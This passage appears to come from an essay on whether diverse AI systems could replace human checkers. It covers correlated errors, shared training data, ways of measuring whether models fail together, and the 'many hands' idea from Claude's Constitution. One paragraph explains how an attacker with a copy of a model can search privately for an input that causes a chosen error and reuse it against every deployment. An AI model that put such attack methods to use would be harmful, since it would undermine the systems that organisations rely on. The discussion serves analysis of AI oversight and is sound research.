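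### When more models help and when only more data will

Cohen and colleagues prove limits on what developers can achieve by training several models on the same data to sort cases into two classes. They distinguish failures caused by chance during training from failures caused by gaps in the data.

Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. If a model misjudges someone because of those choices, training it again on the same data may correct the mistake. Let q be the probability that one trained model misjudges a particular person, and assume that q is less than half. Let r be a limit on how often the model's prediction for that person would change if developers repeated the training with the same random choices but fresh data. For most datasets, the probability that k separately trained models all misjudge the person is at most

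(2q + √r)^k

If q is 5 per cent and r is 1 per cent, five models all fail together at most about three times in 10,000. This guarantee holds for at least 90 per cent of the datasets the developers might have collected.

Retraining on the same data cannot fill a gap in it. In the earlier lender example, the chance that the records include nobody from the small group falls from 37 per cent with 1,000 records to 1 per cent with about 4,600 and 0.1 per cent with about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this need for extra data in general, and warn that running several models gives "false security" unless the data come from genuinely independent sources.

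The extra data can be pooled instead of kept separate. If five lenders each collect 1,000 records and train their own models, all five will miss the group about 0.7 per cent of the time. If they pool their 5,000 records, the group is just as likely to be missing, but all five models can learn from it whenever it is present. Keeping the data separate can help with other kinds of error. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result that two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can fail together less often than a single model trained on the whole dataset does.

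A loan officer who grew up among the missing group might have information that the records leave out, but an AI system trained on another country's records might too. These proofs therefore support finding new sources of information, human or not. They don't establish how much independence is possible among systems built on a shared foundation model, a question Cohen and colleagues leave to future work.

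### Rival AI systems that check one another

Some people want many AI systems for political reasons. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author, argues that the greatest danger from AI is concentrated power. He prefers several competing developers to one, and would add models anyone can download. He also wants developers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs".

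*Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts this world with one that relies on a single, extremely powerful AI built by the most trustworthy people. He argues that a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He says in the interview that he would reconsider if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

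Naam's argument depends more on AI systems having different owners than on their making different errors. Two companies with identical models would still be rivals, so each would have a reason to expose the other's abuses. But if both models overlooked the same flaw in a power station's software, having different owners would not help.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a proposal that society rely on diverse AI systems that balance and correct one another, because the researchers argue that perfectly aligning AI with what people want is mathematically impossible. These systems could replace human checkers only if their mistakes were different enough, and several practical obstacles could delay that.

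### Shared data and shared teachers

AI developers mostly compete to build a single, very capable general model, and few try to build a group of models that complement one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that the resulting models may be so similar because they learn from much of the same public internet, are trained further on people's ratings of their answers, and share the same basic design. Some developers may also train models on other models' answers, which can pass on mistakes even when the developers have no original data in common.

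Developers could reduce the overlap between AI systems by buying records that their rivals lack, taking measurements with their own instruments, trying other designs or excluding text that AI systems wrote. These options are expensive, and the systems all learn from the same internet, so the overlap may last for years. But it is an engineering problem, and people share part of it, since they also read the internet and increasingly learn from AI.

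A limit that is harder to remove arises when only one source of information exists. If doctors have described just 300 cases of a rare disease, every AI system has to learn about it from those 300 cases, and so does every doctor who has never seen a case. A doctor who has treated one more patient knows something the AI systems don't, but only until that patient's records become available to them.

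### Who would pay for diversity

Buyers may not want varied systems even if developers can build them, since each firm can gain individually by using the same algorithm as the others, even when sharing it leaves them all worse off. How serious this problem is depends on who benefits from the variety. A hospital with two AI readers misses fewer tumours when they make different mistakes, so it has a reason to buy a second system that differs from the first, even if that system is slightly less accurate than the market leader.

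An employer has a weaker reason to choose an unusual hiring test. Such a test mainly helps applicants whom other employers have rejected, and the employer gains only if some of them turn out to be good workers. Hedden and Raghavan think this gain matters, because a firm whose competitors all rely on the same limited information can find good candidates whom they overlook, so a shared system has to be fairly accurate to stay in use. But this gain gives employers no reason to prevent repeated rejections that do employers no harm.

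Governments could promote diversity among AI systems. A regulator could limit how much of a market one algorithm serves, and Hedden and Raghavan quote critics who would make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending. Public hospitals that use two AI systems to read scans could require the second to be trained on different data from the first.

An employer that saves money by replacing its managers with software similarly has little reason to keep them for the sake of applicants whom other firms reject. If the law has to protect variety in any case, it could require either varied software or human reviewers, and software might well be cheaper.

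### Proving that two systems differ

Before replacing a human checker with a second AI system, an organisation needs evidence that the two systems make different mistakes. It can get this evidence fairly easily if the right answers later become known, for example from a biopsy or from whether a borrower repays. Without those answers, it can see only whether the systems agree, and they may agree because both are right or both are wrong.

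Gorbett and colleagues prove that agreement between models can reveal little about how many errors they share. Their test uses pairs of opposite statements. If two models each accept exactly one statement in every pair, and accept the same one in 90 per cent of pairs, they could share no errors or both be wrong in all of that 90 per cent. Nobody can rule out either possibility without knowing which statements are true.

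Pairs in which both models contradict themselves narrow this range. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. But a model trained to be consistent will rarely contradict itself, even when it is wrong, so the check works worst on the models an organisation would most want to use.

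Other methods can provide evidence of shared errors, but not proof. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to recognise shared errors from the models' internal activity. Given a random shared error and a random correct agreement, the detector scored the error as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of claim. This fell to between 64 and 66 per cent on new datasets, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

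Tieman and Markou also used their models' open-ended answers to estimate how differently each pair produces text, a method that requires no answer key. Pairs that differed more shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten separate sets of questions. After accounting for the models' ability and for similarity in meaning, the average correlation was −0.22, which explains only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation between pairs. An organisation could use this measure to shortlist second systems, but it would still have to test them.

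The difficulty of proving that errors are independent is not clearly a reason to prefer people to diverse AI systems. An organisation needs cases with known right answers to prove that a doctor and an AI system make different mistakes, just as it does for two AI systems. If it has those cases, it can test the AI system much more easily than the doctor. A doctor who judged 20 cases a day for 250 days a year would need four years to judge 20,000 cases, while an AI system could probably finish them in a day.

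### Outages, attacks and copies

AI systems that make different mistakes can still fail at the same time. Suppose that a hospital uses two systems that each break down independently on one day in 1,000, and that both run in a data centre that fails on one day in 10,000. Both systems would be down on about one day in a million if the data centre never failed, but its failures raise this to about 101 days in a million. Doctors can keep examining patients during such an outage, though they may lack records and electricity. The hospital could solve most of this problem by running the second system at another site or on a computer in its own building.

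Deliberate attacks are harder to prevent. An attacker who has a copy of a model can privately try millions of inputs until one causes the error they want, then use that input against every organisation that runs the model. The same input may also work on other models with similar training. A scam email can reach thousands of people at once too, but usually only some fall for it, and an attacker can't test an attack on a copy of a particular person first.

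This may be the most durable practical reason to keep people involved, since attackers keep adapting to new defences. But it does not establish premise 6, because developers could keep some models secret, replace them often and build them in very different ways. People would also need regular practice to be useful when the AI systems failed.

Identical copies raise a similar concern even without an attacker. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Askell and Carlsmith write there that errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations", and that this may make them more serious or harder to correct. They give this as one reason for Claude to prefer conventional behaviour and avoid drastic action on its own initiative. They also want Claude to avoid making people's views more uniform, because it talks with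 so many people.

The document describes a political danger that makes correlation between copies especially important. People who seized power illegitimately have traditionally needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, any of whom could refuse. If AI systems can do that work, this protection may disappear. Askell and Carlsmith therefore ask Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such a plan requires, and to refuse to help.

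Copies of one model are a weak replacement for many separate people. Suppose a plan needs the cooperation of 100 officials, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. At least one will almost certainly refuse. If 100 copies of a model do the same work and all make the same choice, the chance of a refusal is only 10 per cent. Training the model to refuse more reliably would help, as would using models from developers who answer to different authorities. A law that reserved certain decisions for people would restore the original protection more directly.

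### Questions that depend on what people want

So far, the case for human judgement has mostly concerned questions of fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Whether a patient should have a risky operation to remove the tumour also depends on what that patient wants. Suppose the operation would probably add five years to the patient's life but has a 10 per cent chance of destroying their voice. An AI system might estimate those chances better than any doctor, yet a singer and an accountant could reasonably make different choices, because their preferences partly determine which choice is right for them.

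This reason for consulting people does not depend on uncorrelated errors. If a thousand patients all wanted the same thing, the answers after the first would add nothing to a statistical estimate, but each patient's wishes would still matter in their own case. The reason would also remain if AI systems became more varied or more accurate. A system might learn to predict the singer's choice very well, but its prediction would still be right only if it matched what the singer wanted.

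People can misunderstand their options or regret their choices, so their first answer is not always the best guide to what they want. An AI system can help by explaining the risks or asking questions. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to voice its concerns in such cases but respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including to do something legal but very dangerous.

Many questions combine facts and preferences. Whether an online comment is toxic depends partly on how people react to it, so it makes sense for Li and colleagues to use human answers as the standard. Human answers are a less reliable standard for judging whether one sentence implies another, since a common misreading would count as correct.

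Moral questions are harder to classify. Askell and Carlsmith leave open whether there is a true ethics that binds every rational agent, a consensus that humanity's moral traditions would reach if they grew in ways people endorse, or neither. If there is a true ethics, human moral judgements are evidence about it, and an AI system could in principle be a better judge. If the standard is what people would endorse after reflection, an AI system could help them reflect but could not supply a standard of its own.

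### How many people the argument would protect

Even if all six premises were true, the argument would justify protecting only a small number of people. Suppose that people are equally accurate and that each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the range that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites for human forecasters. The formula for effective votes then gives

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4.2

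so 20 people are worth about 4.2 independent judges. No number of people is worth more than five.

| People consulted | Effective votes | Gain from one more person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 | 0.00002 |
| 8 billion | 5.0 | practically none |

Choosing people with different backgrounds could raise these figures. If the 20 people included five from each of four communities, with a correlation of 0.2 within each community and 0.05 between communities, they would be worth about 7.8 independent votes. This is a reason to choose judges from different communities, but it does not require consulting everyone in them.

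A society also needs different people for different questions, since a good judge of heart scans may know nothing about bridges. Suppose it has 10,000 kinds of important decision, wants 20 independent judges for each, and keeps five times that number to train replacements and cover absences. It would need a million people, or about one in 8,000 people alive today.

The best way to broaden the argument is to say that those million people think independently only because they grew up among many others, with different families, teachers and ways of life. The protection would then extend to the communities that produce good judges, but only as far as each person contributed to someone's useful judgement, and one person could replace another whose contribution was similar. It would give no direct protection to an infant, or to someone with advanced dementia whose judgement nobody will ever consult.
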